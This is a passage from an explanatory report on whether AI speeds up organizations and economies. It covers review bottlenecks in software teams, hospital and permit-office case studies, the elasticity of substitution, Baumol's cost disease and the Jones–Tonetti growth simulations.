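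The record supports two readings. The first is that the bottleneck was real. The load on each reviewer doubled, and careful review never returned to its old speed, even though it covered a much smaller share of the work. If the company had insisted on a thorough human review of every change, AI's gains would have shrunk or the queue would have grown. The second reading is that the bottleneck did not restrain the company for long. Within ten months it had doubled output per developer, largely by deciding that many changes did not need the review they used to get. It did not need faster reviewers to do this, so the premise that an organization cannot skip its slow steps was partly false here.

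Which reading matters more depends on what the skipped reviews would have caught. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for how busy developers were, those who had merged AI-authored code were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These figures would probably have revealed a sudden collapse in quality, but they might miss slower damage, because the data include no outages or security problems and cannot show whether the code has become harder to maintain. Code review also teaches colleagues how the software works, and a company could lose that benefit for a year or more before anyone noticed. People keep sign-offs for other reasons too, including legal responsibility, and these may matter more in a bank or a hospital than at this firm.

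The company was also a favorable setting for adopting AI. It set no limit on AI spending, and spending on one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Many of its code repositories were new. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what an average company should expect.

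### Telemetry from other software teams

Faros, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams, analyzed data from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams for a 2025 study. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, developers on teams with high AI use completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but the time pull requests spent in review rose by 91%. Faros found no significant link between AI use and better performance at the company level.

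Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high AI use, the median wait for a first review rose by 157%, and the median time in review more than quintupled. The number of pull requests merged without human or AI review rose by 31%. Yet developers finished 66% more "epics", which are large features that take several rounds of work. If that figure is right, many teams delivered considerably more despite much longer reviews.

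These numbers come from a vendor, Faros, which has an interest in showing that engineering managers have problems to monitor. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. AI use has been rising, so the high-use quarters usually came later, and the effects of any other change in between, such as a hiring freeze or a new product, would look like effects of AI. Faros also reported only statistically significant relationships, which tends to make published effects look larger. It warns that the 2025 and 2026 data come from different groups of teams, so the growth in review time from one report to the next does not measure a trend.

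Faros found much worse effects on quality than He and colleagues did, with production incidents per pull request more than tripling. Both results could be correct, since a team can fix an outage without formally undoing the change that caused it. The teams also differ. The company that He and colleagues studied had an automated reviewer on most of its pull requests, whereas AI reviewed only a quarter of those in the Faros data.

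### Hospitals and permit offices

Outside software, few organizations publish start-to-finish times from before and after they adopted AI. The best measurement of this kind comes from a randomized trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital groups (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). On randomly chosen days, AI moved suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' reading list. On the other days, the radiologists could still see the AI's markings, but the order of the list did not change.

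Reports came back faster when AI set the order, after a median of 34.1 hours instead of 47, but patients saw no measurable benefit. The median time to a CT scan, a more detailed image that doctors usually order next when they suspect cancer, was 53 days in both groups. Many of these scans had nothing to do with the X-ray, but among scans within 14 days the median was also the same, at 8 days. For patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance, and treatment began no sooner.

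Amdahl's law would predict much of this. Thirteen hours is just over 1% of 46 days, and Woznitza and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of about ten days in the time to diagnosis. So the trial cannot show whether patients kept those thirteen hours or lost them in a later queue. It does show that waiting for the report was a small part of the delay.

The researchers suspect that hospitals lacked the capacity to read images immediately and arrange the next tests. Only 172 of the 13,347 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray, although national guidance recommends same-day scans. In an earlier, smaller study, members of the same team had radiographers read the X-ray at once and send patients with suspicious images straight to a same-day scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 because this removed the wait between steps, which faster reports alone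 did not do.

Permit offices have tried using AI to reduce the number of times a reviewer sees the same application. In Seattle, staff first screen a building application for completeness and then check the plans against the building codes. Applications often fail and come back. For small residential projects, the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* gives a median of 2.6 rounds of screening and 3.7 rounds of plan review, with each round lasting about a month. CivCheck is a program that lets applicants find mistakes before they submit.

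This use of AI can shorten a queue, whereas faster drafting can lengthen it. If an application goes through review 3.7 times, removing one round through better preparation cuts the staff's load by about 27%. In the simple queue with a capacity of 10 a day, that would reduce arrivals from 9 a day to about 6.6, and the average time in review from a day to 0.3 days. When reviewers are nearly at capacity, small changes in load can have a large effect on the wait.

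Seattle's own projections are more cautious. The city estimates that software performing the 34 checks it tested would cut screening from 54.5 days to 29, and that software performing every check would cut it to 8. Plan review would fall from 161 days to 146, or to 117 if the tool removed a whole round. The city calculated these figures from past applications, assuming that applicants correct every error the software finds. The gain in plan review is smaller because about six teams review the plans in parallel, and the city notes that a round gets shorter only if the slowest team finishes sooner.

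Honolulu has used the same software on real applications since 2025. Route Fifty's *How tech sped up Honolulu’s housing permits* (2025) reports that it also reduced the time city reviewers spent on each plan, previously about 60 to 90 minutes, while leaving the final decision to them. According to Hawaii Public Radio's *AI tool will be required for residential permit applications* (2026), early data show that applicants get decisions in half the time. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's notice *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept 1* requires the tool for many home projects but keeps the official plan review.

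The local news organization Civil Beat examined the city's permit data and found a real but less clear-cut improvement. From August 2025 to April 2026, the median wait for a new building permit was 2.5 months, down from four months a year earlier. Of those who applied in August 2025, 30% had a permit within eight months, up from 20%. For commercial buildings, however, the median wait rose from 85 days to about four months.

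It is hard to say how much AI contributed to this. In August 2025 the city also replaced its permit-tracking system, and the new one lets staff skip some stages of review. Only about 130 people had registered to use CivCheck, while the city was processing more than 17,000 permits. The official wait also used to include the months that city staff spent on a first check of each application, but applicants who use CivCheck do that check themselves before the official wait begins. Some of the time saved in the statistics may therefore be time that applicants now spend instead, which is the kind of shifted work that Bartolucci and Vivo warn about.

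The department's trial comes closer to isolating the software's effect. The department says two dozen projects got through the first check in 32.5 days, instead of the 70 it would have expected without CivCheck, but Civil Beat could not verify the analysis. The department chose the projects, and applicants who volunteer for a trial may be better prepared than most. A fifth of the department's positions were vacant, so even clean applications could have to wait for someone to read them.

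Making it easier to apply can also undo some of the gain. St. Louis moved its building permits online in February, and applications rose by 25% in March and April. The city doesn't mention using AI. The City of St. Louis' *Building Division Data* gives the increase as a possible reason the division has been missing its target for issuing permits. The city now plans to hire a senior plan examiner and pay an outside firm to help review plans.

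## Elasticity of substitution: how strongly tasks depend on one another

A firm can use queueing theory to estimate how long a draft will wait for a reviewer, but not how much it loses by having too few reviews. That loss depends on whether extra drafting can make up for the shortage. Drafting can partly replace review if a carefully analyzed design needs less checking than a hasty one, but not if every design needs the same full check. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a single number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma).

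The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much buyers change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. Suppose review becomes 10% more expensive relative to drafting. If the firm then uses about 3% less review per draft, σ is 0.3. If it keeps the same mix, σ is 0, and if it uses about 20% less review per draft, σ is 2. Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

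The change in spending on an input when it gets cheaper shows whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is below 1, people buy more of the input, but not enough to keep its cost share (its fraction of total spending) from falling. Matthew Barnett contrasts two mechanized industries in Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* (2025). Farming used to make up most of the economy in many countries and is now 1% to 2% of US output. Textiles became a larger part of the British economy as powered looms spread. If AI makes drafting very cheap and σ is below 1, drafting's share of spending will shrink as farming's did, and most of the money will go to other steps.

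### From a fixed recipe to free substitution

A production function is a formula for the output that a given set of inputs yields. Economists often use one in which σ stays the same however plentiful one input becomes. For a firm with two equally important tasks, it is:

output = (½ × drafting^r + ½ × review^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Both tasks start at 1, so output is also 1. The table shows what happens if review stays at 1 and only drafting increases.

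| σ | Drafting × 2 | Drafting × 10 | Drafting × 100 | Unlimited drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30 | no limit |

At σ = 0, output equals the smaller of drafting and review, just as more flour makes no more cake without more eggs. At σ = 1, output is the square root of drafting times review. A hundredfold increase in drafting, with review unchanged, then raises output tenfold, and there is no ceiling, though a firm with no review at all still produces nothing. At σ = 2, a firm that abolished review would still produce a quarter of what it did before. The formula is undefined at exactly 0 and 1, but it approaches the values in the table.

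Output has a ceiling when σ is below 1 because r is negative. At σ = 0.5, r is −1, so the drafting term is ½ divided by the amount of drafting. More drafting shrinks that term toward zero but leaves the review term at ½. Output is one divided by the sum of the two terms, so it can approach 2 but not exceed it. When σ is above 1, r is positive, so the drafting term grows without limit as drafting increases.

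Output also depends much less on σ when the change in drafting is small. If drafting doubles, output is 1.25 with a σ of 0.3 and 1.46 with a σ of 2. If drafting increases a hundredfold, the outputs are 1.35 and 30. This makes σ hard to estimate, because most of the data come from small changes, while most of the disagreement about AI concerns large ones.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build their account of economic growth on a function of this kind with σ below 1, so every task in it is a weak link. They note that when tasks are complements, adding a new one can easily reduce output, because it is one more thing that can run short. A new compulsory form at a company is probably a familiar example. An economist who treated tasks as substitutes would instead expect every new task to help.

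### The gain from unlimited productivity

In practice, nobody knows the weights in the formula, but cost shares can replace them. In a competitive market, a buyer pays for each task according to how much a little more of it would add to output, so each group's share of the sum inside the brackets equals its share of total cost.

Suppose AI makes a group of tasks with cost share s infinitely productive, and everything else stays as it was. If σ is below 1, that group's term vanishes, so the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. Raising it to the power 1/r gives the new output as a multiple of the old:

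gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which they put at about 2% of the US economy. Infinitely productive software would raise total output by 0.9% if σ is 0.3, about 2% if σ is 0.5, and about 6% if σ is 0.75. Jones gave the 2% figure to a Stanford audience in May 2026 to illustrate a simple rule that an infinite amount of one task adds roughly that task's share of the economy to total output. The rule holds only for small shares and a σ near 0.5.

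The 2% is also a narrow measure because it covers only the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not the programmers who work for banks and carmakers. Doubling the share would roughly double the gain, but the gain would still be small.

σ matters far more when s is larger. About two-thirds of US output is paid to labor. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of that work, roughly everything a person could do remotely with a computer, so s is one-third. Output then grows by a factor of 1.19, or 19%, if σ is 0.3 (they give 18%). The factor is 1.5 if σ is 0.5 and 3.4 if σ is 0.75. Unlimited cognitive work could therefore enlarge the economy by a fifth or more than triple it, depending on σ, which economists know only roughly.

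### Amdahl's law as a special case

At σ = 0.5 the exponent σ/(1 − σ) equals 1, so the gain is 1/(1 − s). This is the ceiling in Amdahl's law, except that s is a share of cost instead of time. At this σ, r is −1, and the production function has the same form as the multi-step version of the law in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*. Both are weighted harmonic means, which the smallest values dominate.

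Adding up the times of successive steps is therefore equivalent to assuming σ = 0.5. In the product example, where analysis and drafting took 40% of the time, the ceiling was 1.67. If the same 40% were a cost share and σ were 0.3, the ceiling would be 1.24.

This doesn't make Amdahl's law evidence that σ is 0.5. The law concerns the time one job takes, and the steps of that job may be entirely unable to replace one another, as in a fixed recipe with a σ of 0. They correspond to a σ of 0.5 instead because time saved on one step passes automatically to the next. A computer that finishes the parallel part of a program early starts the sequential part early. But drafters who finish early don't automatically become reviewers, and the gain formula assumes that they never do.

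### When the freed workers move

Economists call the movement of people from automated tasks to those that still need them reallocation. Suppose the same kind of labor used to do every task, with equal skill and pay. If AI takes over tasks with cost share s, those tasks also employed a fraction s of the workers. Once these workers have moved, each remaining task has 1/(1 − s) times as much labor as before. Since the remaining tasks are now the only limit on output, output rises by that factor on top of the earlier gain:

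gain with reallocation = (1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive this exponent for the simple case in which people are equally productive at all tasks. It is algebra from a model, and nobody has observed it in a real company. With s at one-third, the two formulas compare as follows:

| σ | Gain if nobody moves | Gain if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
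| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

With a fixed recipe, the whole gain comes from moving people between steps. That gain is 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's ceiling again. This may be the more natural way to connect the law to an organization, because it only requires that effort saved on one step goes into the next, not that one step can replace another.

A hypothetical department has 30 people on equal pay, of whom 10 write drafts and 20 review and test them. AI then takes over all the drafting. If σ is 0.3 and the drafters have nothing else to do, the department produces 19% more than before. If the drafters become reviewers as good as the existing ones, it produces 78% more. If they are only half as good, they add the equivalent of five reviewers and output rises by 49%, so even mediocre retraining adds more than the AI does on its own.

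The department could also lay off the drafters. Output would rise by only 19%, but with two-thirds of the staff, so output per worker would again be 1.78 times the old level. This may be just as good for the owners, particularly if customers don't want 78% more of the product. The effect on the economy depends heavily on where those ten people work next.

Retraining has limits that the algebra leaves out. A drafter may learn to review code in a few months, but only the person with legal authority can give some sign-offs, and adding ten colleagues doesn't give that person more time. Machines may also limit output. In Jones and Tonetti's example of cognitive work, machines and buildings already do half of the remaining work. If all the displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, human labor there would double while the machines stayed the same. The gain at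 σ = 0.3 would then be about 1.48, not 1.78.

The formula also assumes that AI has unlimited capacity for the tasks it can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption in a model of AI research, where σ is below 1 and people and computers divide the work between them. In this model, it is best to assign people to the tasks that are getting the least effort. Suppose a department has ten equally demanding tasks, ten people, and enough AI to do the work of ten more. If AI can do three of the tasks, all ten people should work on the other seven. If it can do eight, four people should work on the remaining two and six should help the AI, which can't by itself give its eight tasks as much effort as the other two get. Teaching the AI a ninth task would then not increase the department's output unless it also bought more computing power.

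### Estimates for whole economies

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their main calculations, based on research into a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues (2022) finds a mean of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025) finds about 0.4 to 0.5. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude more cautiously from the same meta-analysis that capital and labor are complements today, with an elasticity no higher than 1.

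None of these figures measures how well one task replaces another, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper bounds. In their model, capital and labor are perfect substitutes within a task, while the tasks themselves are complements. On a farm, for example, a tractor can replace a person at tilling soil, but no amount of tilling replaces planting. When wages rise, farmers buy more machines, in part because they automate tasks that people used to do. The measured elasticity includes this switching, which makes capital look like a better replacement for labor than it would if the list of automated tasks stayed fixed. It must therefore be higher than σ between tasks.

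If the argument is right, 0.3 is a generous reading of Gechert and colleagues' result. Jones and Tonetti may have come to think so too. Their March draft has 0.3, but a July blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), quotes their value as 0.2. For unlimited cognitive work with nobody moving, the lower value would cut the gain from 19% to 11%. If σ between tasks were as high as 0.7, Oberfield and Raval's top figure for capital and labor, the gain would be a factor of about 2.6. The blogger thinks σ will soon matter much less, because people will no longer be doing the slow tasks.

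Jones and Tonetti also report that computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. The share fell even as computing power became vastly more plentiful after 2000, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

This is good evidence that computing has not replaced everything else, and it may be stronger than it looks, because computers were also taking over new tasks after 2000, which should have raised their share. But the share rose in the 1990s, when computing power was also growing very fast. The chart can't separate the effect of cheaper machines from that of new uses, so it supports a σ below 1 but doesn't help much in choosing between 0.3 and 0.7.

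An estimate of σ for the whole economy may also be a poor guide to any one firm. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a result by Houthakker from 1955. Suppose every factory follows a fixed recipe, so its σ is 0, but some recipes use more labor than others. When wages rise, the factories that use a lot of labor shrink or close, and the others take their customers. With the right mix of recipes, the economy as a whole behaves as if σ were 1, even though no factory has replaced a worker with a machine.

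### What remote work in the pandemic can show

Barnett reaches far more optimistic numbers by asking how easily remote work replaces work that people must do in person. He had a language model label the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it classified about 34% of them as possible to do remotely. He then looked at 2020, when roughly a third of US workers suddenly began working from home. US output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that may have come from people who stopped working altogether. Barnett argues that if in-person work were a strong complement to remote work, output would have fallen much more.

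He fits a production function to US data since 2008 and gets a σ of 12.9, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt". He also considers estimates of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor. In a meta-analysis of 682 such estimates, most were between 1 and 3, but correcting for publication bias suggested a true value nearer 4. For a pessimistic case he uses 0.5, which studies often assume for substitution between food and other goods, since a starving person gains little from a better refrigerator.

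Barnett's scenarios assume that remote work increases 100- to 1,000-fold and that about half of the displaced workers take up in-person tasks. US output roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10. He considers the larger increase more likely.

Barnett's pessimistic case is closer to Jones and Tonetti's calculation than it appears. Both start from about a third of the economy. With s at 34%, σ at 0.3 and no displaced workers moving to other work, the gain is a factor of 1.19. Moving half of the displaced workers raises it to 1.5, and raising σ to 0.5 brings it to 1.9, which is roughly Barnett's doubling. Much of the gap therefore comes from reallocation. The two sides may not disagree about it, since Jones and Tonetti left it out of this exercise to keep it simple.

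Barnett's optimistic case is harder to defend. The pandemic showed that many tasks could be done remotely, but it didn't show that the remaining in-person tasks had become less necessary. A doctor who sees a patient by video is still doing a doctor's work. Barnett acknowledges this but answers that the conclusion is the same, because AI could then take over a larger share of tasks. That is only partly true. If 60% of the economy were remote work and σ were 0.3, unlimited remote work would raise output by 48% if no remote workers switched to in-person tasks, and 3.7-fold if they all did. Both effects are large by normal standards but well short of tenfold. The estimates for skilled and unskilled workers have the same problem that Jones and Tonetti describe for capital and labor, because graduates can take over tasks that other workers used to do.

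A published reply to Barnett makes two further objections to the pandemic data. The tasks that went online were the ones best suited to being online, so they are a poor guide to the others, and government spending held up output in 2020. The reply also disputes that 0.5 is a lower bound, since some estimates of σ between the supplies an industry uses are close to zero. Its main argument is that σ describes how inputs replace each other near their present amounts, and may be quite different after those amounts change a thousandfold.

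An invented economy shows how this can happen. It has 34 hours of remote work and 66 hours of in-person work. People buy home repairs, which take only in-person hours, and advice, which takes nine remote hours for every in-person hour. They are equally happy with an hour's worth of either. If remote work doubles, people buy more advice and fewer repairs, and total output rises from 100 to 134. An economist who measured σ at this point would find that remote hours replace in-person hours perfectly.

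This continues until remote work has grown about 17-fold. By then all 66 in-person hours go into advice, output is 660, and further remote hours add nothing. A thousandfold increase in remote work therefore raises output 6.6 times, whereas extrapolating from the earlier measurement would have given 341 times. The economy had a bottleneck from the start, but nobody could have found it by studying small changes. The example doesn't show where real bottlenecks lie, and a 6.6-fold increase in output would still transform the economy. But the example is a good reason to distrust any forecast that takes a σ of 10 from 2020 and applies it to billions of AI workers.

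Low estimates may also fail to hold for very large changes. Data on capital and labor come from gradual changes too, and businesses faced with a thousandfold change might find substitutes that nobody had a reason to look for before. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is better supported than Barnett's 10, because several kinds of evidence point to complements, but they are still extrapolating when they apply it to infinite productivity.

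### Inside one organization

For a manager, the useful number would be σ between the steps of the firm's own work, such as drafting, review, meetings and sign-off. No published study seems to have measured it, though economists have put such a number into their models. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses σ to describe how the tasks within a single job combine, but it assumes σ rather than measuring it, and sets it to 1 for some results. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) is also theoretical. It treats production as a sequence of steps and shows that its model can take the constant-elasticity form.

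*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 1.17, with a standard error of 1.64. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to more than 4, a range that includes every position in the debate.

Other firm-level research concerns different pairs of inputs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines σ between computing power and researchers inside an AI company. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, uses early data to examine whether businesses are replacing labor with AI, and notes that little evidence exists. Even a precise answer to that question would not show how much review a firm can save by drafting more carefully.

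We can't learn much about σ from the software data that Chen and Stratton collected, even with 300 million work events. Lines of code rose by 30% and completed work by no more than 12%. Suppose coding accounts for a third of the cost of finished software and nobody changed jobs. Completed work should then have risen by about 7% if σ is 0.3, by 9% if σ is 1, and by 10% if code could replace everything else perfectly. It would not have risen at all if the tasks had to be combined in fixed proportions. All four results fit the data. For a change of this size, the gain in completed work is roughly coding's share of the cost times the increase in code, unless σ is very low.

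There may also be no single elasticity to measure. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, point out that a firm often has to train or adapt an AI model for each task before using it, at a cost that doesn't depend on how many times the firm then does the task. Large firms can therefore replace labor where small ones can't, and the elasticity between labor and AI is a result of the paper's economic model instead of an assumption. *AI and jobs* objects more broadly that the same technology may replace workers in one firm and complement them in another, depending on how each has arranged its tasks. A company that starts letting engineers merge low-risk changes without review has changed how its tasks depend on one another, so an earlier estimate of its σ is of little use.

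A firm could still make a rough estimate from its own accounts. Suppose AI halves the cost of a draft relative to the cost of a review, and a year later the firm produces 20% more drafts for each full review. Dividing the logarithm of 1.2 by the logarithm of 2 gives a σ of about 0.26. This works only if managers were free to choose the mix. If the chief executive ordered everyone to draft more, or the law requires a full review of every draft, the figure reflects that constraint instead of how easily the firm can substitute drafts for reviews. The estimate also assumes that little else changed that year, which is true of few firms adopting AI.

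## Baumol's cost disease and growth models with tasks that stay slow

The elasticity formulas compare an economy before and after a single jump in AI's abilities. Growth models track such changes year by year. Several that economists now apply to AI start from the model in William Baumol's 1967 article.

Baumol's model has two sectors that use only labor. Output per hour grows at a steady rate in the fast sector and not at all in the slow one. Workers can change sectors, so pay must be about the same in both, and Baumol assumed that it rises as quickly as productivity in the fast sector. The cost of a unit of output is the hourly wage divided by output per hour. This cost stays the same in the fast sector, because wages and output per hour rise together, but rises without limit in the slow sector, where only wages rise.

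Most later accounts replace Baumol's horn quintet with a string quartet. A half-hour piece takes four players two hours of labor. If a factory worker makes one shirt an hour, the performance costs as much as two shirts. Once the worker can make ten shirts an hour, the performance costs as much as twenty shirts, but still only two hours' wages. People who work as many hours as before can afford just as much music and ten times as many shirts, so "disease" is a rather misleading name.

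What happens next depends on what people want. Baumol expected some slow activities to shrink or even disappear as customers gave them up. But if people insist on having both kinds of output in the same proportions as before, workers have to move to the slow sector, and growth slows:

growth of total output = productivity growth in the fast sector × share of workers still in it

Suppose half the workers start in each sector and productivity in the fast sector grows by 3% a year.

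| Year | Workers in the slow sector | Growth of total output | Total output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% | 1 |
| 25 | 68% | 1.0% | 1.36 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.5% | 1.64 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 1.91 |

Total output can at most double, because even if fast-sector goods took no labor, moving everyone to the slow sector would only double that sector's output. If people instead always spent half their income on each sector's output (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1), nobody would have to move and growth would stay at 1.5%.

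### A firm whose drafts get cheaper

The same arithmetic applies to a budget. Suppose a firm spends $80 on drafting and $20 on review for each document, and AI cuts the cost of drafting to a tenth. The document now costs $8 + $20 = $28, and review's share of the cost has risen from 20% to 71%, although the reviewers' speed and pay haven't changed. If the cost of drafting falls to a tenth again, the total falls only to $20.80, and review makes up 96% of it.

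The firm now pays 72% less per document, so review's 71% share of the budget is not in itself evidence that the review department has become wasteful. A manager can still use the share to decide where to look for further savings. Halving the cost of review would now save $10 per document, compared with $4 for drafting.

In Baumol's model, the slow work also gets more expensive in absolute terms, because employers elsewhere can pay more for the same people. If the reviewers' pay rises by half, review costs $30, or 79% of the $38 total. Charles Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but today there are more radiologists and they earn more. Jones argues that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of a job can make the person who does the rest more valuable.

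The firm's costs fell by a factor of 3.6, which is also the speedup that Amdahl's law would give if drafting took 80% of the cycle time. But the cost disease doesn't limit how fast any one job can go. Suppose ten documents need ten days of review each. One reviewer would take 100 days and ten reviewers would take ten days, for the same total wages. Review could therefore be 71% of the cost whether the firm delivers quickly or has a long backlog. A step can also take a long time but cost little, like the sign-off that took ten days but perhaps only an hour of paid reading.

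### Why growth can stay steady

According to Conversable Economist, average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period in which electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived. None of these inventions permanently raised the growth rate, though it may have taken all of them to keep it at 2%. If the slow sector had always contained the same activities, growth should have fallen toward that sector's rate long ago.

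Aghion and colleagues explain this steadiness by modeling automation as a shift of tasks from people to capital, such as machines and software. The economy needs many tasks, which people do at first. The tasks are complements, with a σ below 1, so the ones that people still do limit total output.

An older model by the economist Joseph Zeira also treats automation as capital taking over tasks, but with a σ of 1. Long-run growth of income per person is then

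growth = growth of general technology / (1 − capital's share of income)

If technology grows by 1.33% a year, a capital share of one-third gives income growth of 2%. If automation raises the capital share to one-half, growth rises to 2.7%. More automation should therefore have raised growth and the capital share, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

When σ is below 1, two opposing forces act on capital's share. Automating another task raises the share, because more of the economy's spending goes to machines. But as machines accumulate, their output gets cheaper, and people don't buy enough more of it to offset the lower price, so the share falls. This second force is Baumol's effect. Which force is stronger depends on how quickly automation proceeds.

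Aghion and colleagues show that the forces can cancel out if machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. Long-run growth per person is then that fraction divided by (1 − σ). If σ is 0.5 and the fraction is 1%, growth is 2% a year. People would do 37% of the tasks after a century and about 14% after two, but growth would hardly change. The gain from reallocation recurs every year because the same workers concentrate on slightly fewer tasks, which raises the output of the tasks that are holding the economy back.

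In the paper's example, capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at about one-third, even as the share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive. An economy could therefore have 95% of its tasks automated and still pay most of its income to workers.

Automation doesn't always raise output in this model, because it spreads the same machines over more tasks. Output rises only if each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labor, so an economy with few machines would gain nothing from automating more tasks.

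Growth explodes if machines take over every task, because labor no longer limits output and machines can produce more machines. Suppose a society invests 20% of its output, 5% of its machines wear out each year, and a machine produces 40% of its own value annually. The stock of machines then grows by 8% − 5% = 3% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the growth rate rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. No slow task stops this, though a real economy would eventually run short of something else, such as land or energy. The same reasoning applies to research. Aghion and colleagues find that if AI does part of the work of producing ideas but people remain essential for the rest, the human part can prevent an explosion.

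### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti use this theory to make measurements and forecasts. Their latest full draft, version 0.4, is dated March 29, 2026, and includes a warning that its numbers may change. Charles Jones presented revised forecasts in May.

The draft tries to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not account for. In US private business this averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti divide it into two parts:

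productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects all tasks equally. Labor productivity, adjusted for changes in labor's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year, while machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At a σ of 0.3, concentrating labor on fewer tasks would by itself have raised labor productivity by 1.7% / 0.7, or 2.4% a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. Nearly all the growth must then have come from machines, which on this estimate improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

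However, a firm gains almost nothing at the moment it automates a task. It switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so a task that cost $100 by hand costs $100 by machine. The gain comes later, as the machine becomes cheaper relative to the worker. If the machine's cost advantage grows by 3.6% a year, the task costs about $70 after ten years, compared with $100 if a person were still doing it.

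Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did in 1950 but had never taken over any others. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero instead of 42%, and further improvement would barely have mattered. The economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth, with productivity rising by about 12% over the 73 years instead of 140%.

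This result supports both sides of the debate about bottlenecks. Making machines better at a fixed set of tasks achieves very little in the long run, as Baumol argued. But machines also took over new tasks, and this produced most of the growth.

The 87% figure is far less certain than it looks. Nobody kept records of which tasks machines did in 1957, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true automation rate were half as high, the estimated gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that automation mattered much. The lost growth also varies with σ, from 57% when σ is 0.1 to 134% when σ is 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have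 fallen.

Earlier versions gave different estimates. The Jones and Tonetti draft of January 2026 put the loss at essentially all productivity growth. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past economic growth to automation, possibly using a broader measure of growth. It seems safe to say that automation contributed a lot, but not to rely on any one percentage.

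### Two simulations of the future

For the forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output goes into producing ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This feedback speeds up growth, but less than it would if no tasks still needed people.

Each simulation has three variants. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, about 3% of tasks always need people. In the baseline, the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

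In one simulation, which assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. The three variants end very differently, with exploding growth if machines do everything and growth of about 0.5% a year if some tasks always need people. But their paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth figures from that period could not show whether the last few tasks would ever be automated.

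The other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. "Infinite" means only that nothing in the model limits growth any more.

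The figures have moved with each version:

| Version | Income above trend in 2040, historical pattern | Income above trend in 2060, historical pattern | Growth in 2040, computer pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 4% | 19% | none given |
| March draft | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May slides | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

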